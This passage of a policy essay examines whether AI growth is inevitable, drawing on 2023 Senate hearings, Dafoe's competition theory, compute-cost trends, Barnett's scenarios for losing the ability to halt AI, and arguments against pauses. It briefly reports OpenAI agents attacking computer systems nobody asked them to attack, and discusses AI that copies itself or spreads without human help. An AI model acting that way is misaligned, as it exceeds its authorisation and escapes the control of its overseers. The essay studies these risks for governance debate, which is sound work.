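| The future of journalism | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Election deepfakes | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Insiders' perspectives | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 8 |

On the narrowest count, 8 of the 21 witnesses (38 percent) came from industry. Adding the three whom Leach labels as partly industry and two former employees brings the total to 13 (62 percent). That share is close to Leach's ten in sixteen, but it includes some odd representatives of the industry's point of view, such as Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

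"Overwhelmingly" is therefore too strong for the series as a whole. It is more accurate for the first three hearings, which dealt with general rules for AI and where a pause was most likely to come up. Five of the nine witnesses there worked for companies that made AI models or chips, and only two had no industry label.

A rough comparison between hearings, which Leach doesn't make, could help test whether senators take the premise of inevitability from company witnesses. If they do, they should voice it less when no company testifies. At the sixth hearing, in 2024, most of the witnesses were former insiders and critics. In the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, a senator, evidently Blumenthal, said that the testimony had "assured us that the horse was not out of the barn", which is nearly the opposite of the genie remark. This fits the idea that what senators think is possible depends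 on whom they invite, but one remark can't establish that. In the same speech, the senator also again described AI as a gold rush whose pressures were overwhelming.

### What the senators said about a pause

Leach quotes Blumenthal's July 2023 remark that a pause was not going to happen, but leaves out a longer exchange from the first hearing, on 16 May. Near the end, the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, brought up the open letter and asked the three witnesses whether they would support a six-month moratorium. None wanted one in the form the letter proposed, but they gave quite different reasons, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

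Altman objected to the design of the six-month pause. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six. He thought companies should have to meet safety standards before training a model, and he asked what they were supposed to do once the six months were up. He also expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and need to pause. Christina Montgomery of IBM was "not sure how practical it is to pause" and wanted companies to focus on ethics and safety instead. Hawley asked whether a pause wouldn't help with that, and she repeated that safety should be the priority. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He was more concerned about companies releasing AI to 100 million people without any outside review.

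Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries wouldn't either. He was fine with safeguards but would be "very, very worried" about a flat stop. Booker said more bluntly, "There will be no pause." He said it was nice to call for one, but no existing body could enforce it.

Two months before his remark in July, Blumenthal had listened to three witnesses discuss a pause and had explained that he opposed it because of competition with other countries. That may have been a poor reason, and he heard no witness argue the other side at any length, but the option had come up in front of him and he had turned it down. This exchange changes how we should read the July remark, which on its own looks like either a bare forecast or, as Leach has it, a belief in inevitability shutting out an option.

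Booker's reply is better evidence of suppression. He objected that nobody could enforce a pause, yet senators had spent much of that morning discussing how to create an agency that could have. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted it to issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed that it should be able to put a company out of business, and suggested that it cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power or with certain abilities. Welch compared it to the licensing of nuclear reactors. Such an agency could have paused frontier training by declining to issue licences, but nobody made the connection when Booker said that no such body existed. Perhaps they had stopped regarding enforcing a pause as a problem to solve. Or perhaps it was late in a hearing of nearly three hours, and Booker was right about the law as it stood.

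The same discussion of licences counts against another of Leach's claims, that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or to limit the companies' power. Both men favoured licensing, which can do both if the agency is strict. Altman also told Senator Dick Durbin that, although the idea sounded impractical, the United States could make international standards work because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive chips and US power over the companies. He would probably not have argued this if he thought AI was beyond all control.

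At the second hearing, in July, Blumenthal spoke of "an inexorable flow of development" and said people could condemn or regret it, but it was real. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he also cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that the country could do things most people thought impossible. So he had no general doubts about what government could achieve, but he wanted to direct that effort at the dangers of AI and took the growth itself as given.

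Immediately after dismissing a pause that day, Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had visited China's main institutions a month earlier, said the closest competitor was probably Britain. He thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China, and said its developers were mostly building copies not nearly as good as the originals. As of 2023, this testimony weighed against the main reason Blumenthal had given in May for rejecting a pause. Blumenthal did not connect the two, and went on to ask Bengio about running research laboratories jointly with allies.

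### Determinism on all sides

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds deterministic language about AI among people who agree on almost nothing else, which makes it hard to attribute the idea of inevitability to companies' interests alone. The paper compares one text from each of three camps. A statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents those who fear that AI will cause human extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

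Oldenburg and Papyshev asked whether each text describes AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape. In their reading, MIRI treats catastrophe as virtually certain without drastic intervention. Andreessen treats prosperity as the sure result of free markets and technology if governments don't interfere. DAIR explicitly rejects determinism but holds that AI will keep entrenching inequality unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp sees the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies that seem worth discussing.

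The difficulty with this argument is that predicting something will happen unless people act is a way of urging them to act. MIRI calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate the development of superintelligence, and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems. Whatever determinism their texts contain has not stopped them from proposing limits, and neither text frames AI growth as inevitable. Andreessen's text comes closer, but even he worries that regulation could hold AI back.

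Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in government policy, including the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which applied special rules to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They object that this treats more computing power as more danger and overlooks what happens when people use AI. That may be a fair criticism of the order as a way to manage risk. But a cap on the computing power used to train a model would need a similar threshold, so a policy based on a deterministic picture of AI can still give a later government the means to limit it.

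Their own proposal, "pragmatic governance", is for governments to collect evidence of what AI does in practice, try out policies on a small scale and revise them. They concede that this might underestimate catastrophic risks, which nobody can observe until it is too late, but reply that governments can treat worst cases as hypotheses to test and debate. Someone who wants a cap before any disaster happens may find this no more helpful than determinism. Officials would not consider a cap just because people stopped calling AI growth inevitable.

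Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach officials. They suggest lobbying and the media as possible routes and leave the question for others to investigate through interviews.

### Asking for less than one wants

The people who most feared advanced AI were the best placed to put a slowdown on the agenda, but for years most of them did not propose one. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI and was part of this group, described this in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay she published in December 2022, three months before the pause letter. In her experience, people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea. She found this strange because they had spent years on the ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence and thought it might succeed, yet they considered it unrealistic to persuade people not to build dangerous machines.

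Grace reported several reasons she had heard for not advocating a slowdown. Some people thought it would be futile, or would hold back careful developers and hand the lead to reckless ones. Others worried about antagonising AI researchers, whose goodwill they needed for safety work to have any influence. She argued that people had rarely examined these reasons properly, and that societies decline to pursue valuable technologies more often than her colleagues assumed.

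Worry about antagonising researchers is a clear case of anticipated reactions. Safety advocates valued their good relations with AI companies and guessed, without anyone having to threaten them, that a campaign against the companies' main activity would damage those relations. The school administrators of Springdale had reasoned in the same way. Fear that a slowdown would help reckless developers is different, because it is a judgment about the policy itself.

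Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against building superintelligence, and his colleague Gabe have given a similar account of people who wanted a halt but asked for less. Such accounts are valuable because the behaviour they describe leaves almost no public trace. But the people who give them are impatient with their own allies, and may sometimes think an ally has lost their nerve when that ally really prefers milder rules.

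The Senate hearings show how hard it is to tell these apart. Three signatories of the pause letter testified in 2023, Marcus in May and Bengio and Russell in July. In their opening statements, Bengio and Russell warned of losing control of AI, but neither mentioned a pause. Bengio asked for licences, independent audits, restrictions on systems that pose unacceptable risks and far more spending on safety research. Russell wanted a kill switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers, and compulsory recalls of systems that broke the rules. He thought recalls would push companies to understand their models, because a company that could not show it had fixed the fault might go out of business.

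Bengio and Russell may have expected the senators to dismiss a pause and so asked for what they thought they could get. Or they may have come to prefer licences and recalls, which would last longer than a six-month pause. The hearing's title, "Principles for Regulation", also invited proposals for permanent rules. Later that afternoon Blumenthal remarked that "some of the experts" had written in favour of a pause. Bengio and Russell, who were there as witnesses, were among those experts, but he did not ask them about it.

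Marcus's sworn testimony is mixed evidence that talk of inevitability kept a pause off the agenda. He told Hawley that he did not know whether companies needed to pause the training of GPT-5, which is a doubt about the measure itself. But after Booker's outburst, he agreed that a pause was not "a realistic thing in the world" and said that he had signed the letter to draw attention to how serious the problems were. He gave way even though Hawley, at least, had seemed willing to hear the case for a pause. A signatory who publicly disowns the letter's literal request gives senators a reason to take it less seriously and the next advocate a reason to ask for something smaller.

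### How the evidence does on the four tests

Some people clearly wanted a pause. Marcus said the letter had about 27,000 signatures, although his own testimony shows that not every signer supported stopping work for six months. The hearings offer much less evidence that anyone wanted other limits. None of the passages that Leach quotes contains a request for a cap, a slowdown or a prohibition, so the study can't show that senators excluded those options.

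We can trace this barrier only in part. The May exchange shows when discussion of a pause ended at that hearing and who dismissed the idea. Blumenthal also placed in the record a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter, but none of the 21 witnesses came from the institute. Much of the selection that Kingdon described happens earlier, when staff choose witnesses and draft bills, and public transcripts reveal little about that stage.

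Whether belief in inevitability was the barrier depends on the person. Booker is the clearest case, because he allowed that people might have just reasons for wanting a pause and objected only that it could not happen. Blumenthal's objection in May rested on foreign competition, so he might have accepted a pause that bound everyone, but nobody asked him. Altman disliked the measure itself. Counting all three objections as belief in inevitability would obscure these differences.

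The evidence is weakest on comparison. Leach examines no hearings on other technologies and no legislature other than the Senate. Comparing countries may not help much either. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite work by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable, although the four countries have since developed it in different ways. If the belief is the same everywhere, it can't explain why some governments consider stronger limits than others.

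Senate hearings can be compared over time, but the comparison points to a cause other than belief in inevitability. In May 2025 Altman testified again, alongside the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft. Fortune (2025) described that hearing as being about winning the race to dominate AI, and contrasted it with Altman's earlier call for a federal agency to license powerful models. Booker's questions in 2023 had shown that licensing is compatible with thinking AI is inevitable. If interest in licensing faded, rivalry with China is a more likely reason than a belief that nobody can stop AI.

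## The case that competition makes continued growth hard to avoid

People who defend the word "inevitable" usually rely on the competitive claim that no company or country can stop the growth of AI capability alone because a rival would carry on. On this view, legislators should spend their limited time on measures that could work, and Blumenthal was right when he said in 2023 that "the world won't wait" for a pause.

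The political scientist Allan Dafoe published a theory of this kind in 2015, years before he joined Google DeepMind, where he directs frontier safety and governance. The theory covers all technology and explains how people's free choices can together produce an outcome that looks fixed in advance.

### How free choices produce a fixed outcome

Dafoe started from a disagreement among scholars. Some study a single invention closely, find false starts, competing ideas and real decisions, and conclude that people shape technology. Others compare centuries and find trends that nobody seems to have chosen, such as ever faster transport and ever greater use of energy. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Dafoe argued that both patterns are real but appear at different scales. He proposed competition as the missing mechanism behind the long trends.

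A group can choose to ignore a new technology. But every way of life needs resources to continue, and more of them to spread, so sooner or later it has to compete with others. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed, its neighbours can either adopt the technology too or gradually lose resources to that group, perhaps in a war. After a few centuries the technology is everywhere. Every group had a choice, but those that chose differently have changed their minds or disappeared, so it looks as though nobody had one. Dafoe accepts the old saying that technology only opens a door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

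Competition can have this effect even when wars and bankruptcies are rare, because people anticipate them and act to avoid them. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane. He concedes that this makes the theory harder to test. If a government arms itself against an attack that never comes, one historian can attribute the buildup to the threat and another to an ideology of military greatness. The same difficulty arises with AI, since a chief executive who believes a rival is close behind will race whether or not that is true.

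Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. He says the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the skill. He probably overstates the loss, since Japanese lords kept some firearms throughout. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers were sending people abroad to learn Western industry.

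Japan's example supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows restraint lasting two centuries. Dafoe says that Japan's choice held as long as Western powers left the country alone, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected it. Someone who wants a ten-year slowdown in AI could accept Dafoe's theory, since it allows for restraint that lasts much longer.

Japan is only one country, and Dafoe chose it because it is an unusually clear case. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* similarly argues that competition between states in general makes political leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Since most states rely on technology from abroad, this argument mainly explains why followers catch up. It is less clear that it explains why the leading state keeps advancing.

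### When the theory applies

In Dafoe's account, the outcome looks determined only under two conditions. The technology must give its users an advantage in trade or war, so the theory can't explain the design of bicycles. Rivals must also be able to conquer those who decline the technology or take their customers. AI fairly clearly meets both conditions.

It is less clear that AI policy meets the condition of scale. The theory is about large groups over long periods, and Dafoe allows that individuals can decide a great deal locally and in the short run. He says he joined DeepMind partly because much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments in history, and he thinks AI is such a moment. That is hard to reconcile with strict determinism about AI, unless those few people can affect how it arrives but not whether it does.

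The competitors must also be unable to act together. Dafoe says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could deploy AI only as far as was safe. He also notes that military competition has declined in modern times, which may weaken the constraint. So his theory gives reason to expect that one company or country will fail if it tries to stop alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement among competitors.

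### Companies

In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said his company had delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei tells this story to his company's credit, but it is also good evidence that competition makes continued growth hard to avoid, since Anthropic gave up a commercial opportunity and delayed the race by a few months at most.

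Holding back would cost an AI company far more today. Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reports that OpenAI's passed $40 billion a year in August, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025. A company that paused training could keep selling its existing models, but in a market growing this fast it might lose most of the new customers to a competitor with a better one. OpenAI also has to attract investors, since it filed in June to sell shares to the public and was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026).

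Companies have also promised to spend money they have not yet earned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $900.9 billion under purchase and lease agreements, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about 87 percent of a year's revenue at the October pace. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion.

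If a law stopped every developer at once, Anthropic would no longer need to fear losing customers to a rival, but it would still owe the $70.7 billion. A pause in training would not waste all of that computing power, since much of it presumably serves existing customers. Still, a company that has signed contracts on the assumption of rapid growth has a reason to oppose even a limit that binds everyone. The companies signed these contracts voluntarily, and the result is the kind of lock-in that Winner warned about.

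Shareholders put less pressure on Anthropic than one might expect. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Its founders will control 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors. Outside investors would struggle to vote out managers who slowed down, though they could refuse to lend the company more money.

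Short pauses in training do happen. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Kahn, 2026). A rich company can withstand a two-week pause, but that does not show it could withstand the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

### The United States and China

Governments have more to lose than companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If that is even roughly right, Japan's grace period of two centuries is a poor guide, because a country could fall dangerously far behind within one presidential term. No government that believed this would slow down for long without proof that its rivals had slowed down too.

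For a time, the United States could have regulated frontier AI almost alone. Amodei told CFR's audience that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. He considered DeepSeek, whose model caused some panic in Washington in early 2025, the first Chinese company to match their engineering. An American law passed in 2023 might have covered nearly every frontier developer, but the same law today would leave out some serious competitors.

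Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead. Officials who support the controls must think that a government can slow another country's AI development by restricting its access to computing power. They can't consistently say that policy has no effect on capability growth, though they can still say that slowing their own side would be foolish.

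The United States and China are also in different positions. In Dafoe's story about Japan, the Americans had the steamships. A country that is behind can plausibly say that others are forcing it to compete, but the leader creates some of that pressure and has more freedom to choose. If it is a year ahead, it can slow down for several months and still be in front. However, the leader may not know how far ahead it is, and Chinese officials have no reason to reassure it.

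### Cheaper training and models that anyone can copy

Even if the leading companies and countries all stopped, others could in time reach the same level at lower cost. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Amodei's figure for the fall in cost, in early 2025, was about 4. The estimates are so far apart that they lead to quite different worlds, as one can see by applying them to a training run that costs $1 billion now, assuming that the price of computing power stays the same:

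| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 4 times | $250 million | $63 million | $16 million |
| 60 times | $17 million | $280,000 | $4,600 |

At the slow end, only large companies and governments could match today's best model for several years, while at the fast end a hobbyist could do it in three years. A cap on computing power would weaken at the same rate, because developers could build better models each year without exceeding it. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the cap.

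Copying a finished model is easier still. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster of chips can run it. Governments therefore have little hope of withdrawing a model from circulation once its developer has published it.

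Diffusion makes it hard to undo growth that has already happened, but the next advance at the frontier still depends largely on money. Amodei said in 2025 that spending on the smartest models was rising about tenfold a year, while the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling fourfold. Together, these trends would multiply the effective resources behind the best model by about 40 each year. On the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use, spending accounts for about 60 percent of that growth (log 10 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.62). A few companies control that spending, and the data centres it pays for are hard to hide. If spending stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, though perhaps more slowly, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

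### People who say that a stop is impossible

In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 conversation with John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, Amodei says of a pause, "I think it's just not possible." His first reason is that America's adversaries would keep building the technology. His second is that when he had proposed even slight restraint, he found "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

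The first reason is Dafoe's. The second describes opposition from very wealthy people, which is closer to what Bachrach and Baratz called power. That opposition may explain why a limit would not pass, but it does not show that a limit would fail once passed. Amodei also did not regard the pace as fixed. He told Collison that he would accept 9 percent annual economic growth instead of 10 in exchange for protection against the risks, and a year later he was calling on companies to slow down.

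The forum writer who posted the excerpt noticed a conflict with Anthropic's plans. In 2023 the company wrote that the world might need to halt AI progress if AI turned out to be too hard to make safe. If a halt is impossible, Anthropic has no plan for what to do in that case.

Amodei runs a company that sells AI and is preparing to sell shares, so he benefits if people think nobody can stop the industry. That is a good reason to check what he says, but his incentives don't determine whether Chinese developers would carry on. People without those incentives have reached the same conclusion, including some of the safety advocates Katja Grace described. Dafoe's job at Google DeepMind might also influence how he applies his theory to AI now, but he published the theory as an academic.

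Government statements often express a goal rather than a claim that AI growth is unavoidable. The Trump administration, for example, called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A government that wants to win might reject a joint halt even if China offered one and inspectors could enforce it. Competition would still drive AI forward in that case, but officials could hardly say they had no alternative.

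### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, so his bias is opposite to Amodei's. He argues that governments can still restrain AI but may lose the ability to. He asks whether the major governments could impose strict enough limits if they all came to think frontier AI was too dangerous. He sets aside whether they ever will agree, which people who find the race argument convincing see as the main obstacle.

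Under the limits Barnett has in mind, governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power and move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the threshold easier to evade, and let other countries check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models. He thinks this is feasible today because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. The United States and China also dominate AI and world politics, so an agreement between them could bring in their allies.

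He then lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option. He judges four to be reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. Three of the reversible ones are political: AI companies' influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of credible punishment for cheating. The five almost impossible to reverse are all technical: continued progress in efficiency, new methods that need much less computing power, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help.

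Barnett thinks governments could overcome most of the obstacles that people usually cite when they say a stop is impossible, namely rivalry and lobbying. The obstacles he considers permanent lie mainly in the future, except for efficiency gains, which are well under way. His categories are judgments, and he gives no probabilities. Given Congress's record over the past few decades, one might doubt that company influence is so easy to reverse.

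Much of his argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Until a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments need to watch only large clusters of chips. Once one exists, they have to worry about every small cluster that could run it. A country could not reassure its rivals by deleting the model, because it can't prove that it has destroyed every copy.

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, so he recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, require companies to report what their models can do, and open talks between Washington and Beijing. None of this would stop AI development, and he thinks it would be fairly cheap. But someone could have warned in 2023 that time was running out and could say the same in 2030, so the warning is hard to check without a way to tell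 when it is too late.

His plan is also more convincing for a short stop than for a long one. He thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research as well as chips, because efficiency improves so quickly. Limits on research are much harder to verify, since a secret research programme needs no large building. He expects that world leaders would refuse intrusive inspections today, although he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them for nuclear weapons.

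If Barnett is broadly right, how hard it is to limit AI growth depends on when governments try. Restraint was easier in 2023 than it is now, and it will probably be harder in 2030, until at some unknown point no government could manage it. This weakens the advice to leave impossible measures out of debate. Officials should discuss soon any limit that is possible now but may not be later, even if they decide against it. If they skip the discussion because they think the limit is already impossible, they are unlikely to fund the chip tracking that would keep it possible. Competition gives them a sound reason not to waste time on a pause by one country alone, but they can't learn whether China would accept a joint pause without raising the subject.

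### What the position predicts

If competition is the real obstacle, limits should be debated seriously once coordination becomes easier, however people talk about AI. Coordination might become easier because engineers find a reliable way to verify what chips are doing, or because China signals that it would accept inspections. Officials might then negotiate a cap while still calling AI unstoppable in speeches. But persuading a senator that AI growth is a human choice should achieve little while the senator still expects Chinese developers to carry on. Measures that need no foreign consent, such as safety testing and export controls, should reach lawmakers first.

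If talk of inevitability suppresses options, limits should get a hearing after the talk changes, even if the rivalry stays the same. Coordination gets harder each year as chips spread and training gets cheaper, which helps to distinguish this explanation from competition. If lawmakers began to take stronger limits more seriously without any improvement in verification or in relations with China, competition would be a poor explanation for their earlier silence.

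Fear complicates this test because a frightening incident could make governments readier to accept inspections, as Barnett expects, and could also change how people talk about AI. The order of events would then matter. Officials also act on beliefs about their rivals that may be out of date. Blumenthal, for example, did not return to the idea of a pause after Russell testified that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China.

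## The case that limits were considered and rejected on their merits

Both explanations so far depend on what people thought was possible. A third is that people heard the case for pauses and caps and decided that these limits would do more harm than good. If so, we don't need a belief in inevitability or a foreign rival to explain why the limits failed.

Pauses, at least, have had plenty of discussion. Senator Hawley asked three witnesses about the 2023 letter's request for a pause, and researchers argued about it in print that year. By September 2026 a poll had found that half of American adults wanted to pause advanced AI. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, reports this result but objects that if AI companies struggle to measure catastrophic risk, regulators may do no better. This objection is weaker against a cap on computing power, which inspectors could enforce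 without measuring risk, though officials would still need some idea of the risk to set the cap.

### What extra time would have bought in 2023

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also wrote that the earlier proposals "made little sense back then", because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

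On this argument, the value of a pause depends on when it comes. Suppose a country can pause for one year in total before its rivals catch up. It should save that year until researchers have models whose failures they can learn from. A six-month pause in 2023 would have used up half of the year too early.

Amodei was writing in hindsight, so his essay isn't evidence of why anyone rejected a pause at the time. But Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in September 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose argued that researchers make AI safe through trial and error. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already control fairly well. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and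 Belrose thought that little of it had proved useful.

Amodei's support for a slowdown in 2026 is some evidence that he had judged the earlier proposals on their merits. He says he came to support it because AI was improving much faster and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Both developments make a slowdown more valuable, but neither makes it easier to arrange, so they would not have persuaded someone who had opposed it only because it seemed impossible.

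However, extra time has uses besides research on models. The 2023 letter proposed that companies and outside experts spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and that developers help governments build institutions to oversee AI. Neither task requires a dangerous model to study. Amodei now says that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate, which was equally true in 2023. Governments could also have begun tracking chips while nearly every frontier developer was American. Six months would have been too short for much of this, so the argument is stronger against the pause the letter requested than against a longer one. Anyone who accepts Amodei's reasoning about 2023 should probably also accept his conclusion that slowing down makes sense now.

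### Computing power that piles up

Belrose also argued that a pause could make AI more dangerous once it ended. Most proposals would stop the training of new models but not the development of better chips, which have many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a pause, the improvement would be

improvement = 2^(years ÷ 2.5)

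or 16 times after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could put all of this into their next models. Researchers call the unused capacity a hardware overhang. Belrose feared that it would make capability jump instead of climb, so that nobody could test each generation of models and use it to help control the next.

For the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, the same formula gives an improvement of only about 15 percent. But the formula counts only cheaper chips, and companies could also buy more chips. The economist Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, notes that investment in computing power has kept growing despite talk of a pause, and calls it "the real variable to watch". If spending and efficiency kept growing at the rates Amodei gave in 2025, developers would end a one-year pause in training with about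 40 times the effective resources for their next model. That is close to the worst case, because a company that could not train new models would have less reason to buy chips and would use many of its existing ones to serve customers.

Even then, the pause would not have made AI more capable than it would otherwise have been, because developers would have had the same fortyfold growth without it, spread over the year. The danger is sudden growth, so we should compare it with how sudden progress would be if nobody paused. Belrose expected gradual progress by default, partly because each improvement in a model takes a much larger increase in computing power. That assumption looks less safe now, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026 without any pause, although not every measure of capability shows the same break. Amodei attributes the recent acceleration mainly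 to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. If he is right, limiting that process could make growth smoother.

Governments could lift a pause in stages. Belrose replied that this would only soften the jump, and that politicians were unlikely to follow a careful schedule. But neither a slowdown nor a cap that stays in place involves lifting limits all at once. Governments could also restrict the supply of chips during a pause. The overhang is therefore a good reason to avoid a long pause that ends abruptly while chip production continues, but a much weaker reason to reject limits in general.

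### Rules that favour the companies already ahead

David Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council of science advisers. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his argument that the companies could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it. But he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", meaning a group of companies that agree not to compete. He also opposed any government approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do.

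*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson in The Patriot Post, gives an economic reason for the second objection. An audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a large company can afford it more easily than a startup can, whereas liability grows with the harm a product causes. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Erickson says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which makes it poor evidence of what conservatives think, but the point about fixed costs is standard. O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) had already warned that requiring a licence before training would make it hard for small businesses and open-source developers to compete.

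Cowen doubts that the leaders of AI companies are mainly trying to capture their regulators. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, and that each wants to win the race. He may well be right, but a sincere leader could still welcome rules that happen to hold back rivals.

A better reply is that different limits hurt different companies. Approvals and audits favour large companies unless the law exempts small ones, but a pause on training anything beyond today's best models would stop the leaders first. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, developers of open models would catch up during a six-month pause, and the leading companies would lose the advantage the pause was supposedly meant to protect.

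The antitrust objection is also separate from the question of whether to slow down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure safety talks. Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, and even Erickson's column treats talks between competitors about how fast to move as a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. If they are right, Sacks was inviting the companies to make an agreement that might be illegal. Congress could avoid the problem by setting one limit for every company, since the companies would then not need an agreement.

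### Doubts about self-improving AI

The main worry behind recent calls for a pause is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, partly for this reason. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group at Georgia Tech, replied that self-improving software would not lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If IGP is right, a pause would have most of its drawbacks but few of its benefits.

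IGP also pointed out that three years after the 2023 letter humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3 percent. This is weak evidence, because the letter's signatories were worried about models that did not yet exist. O'Shaughnessy argued more carefully in 2023 that predictions of superintelligence rested on doubtful assumptions, including that companies could keep paying for ever more computing power. On that view, licences aimed only at such a speculative danger would probably have "steep costs in exchange for minimal benefits". It was reasonable then to doubt that investors would keep paying, but that doubt looks much weaker now. Companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training at the time, whereas Anthropic's commitments alone now run to hundreds of billions.

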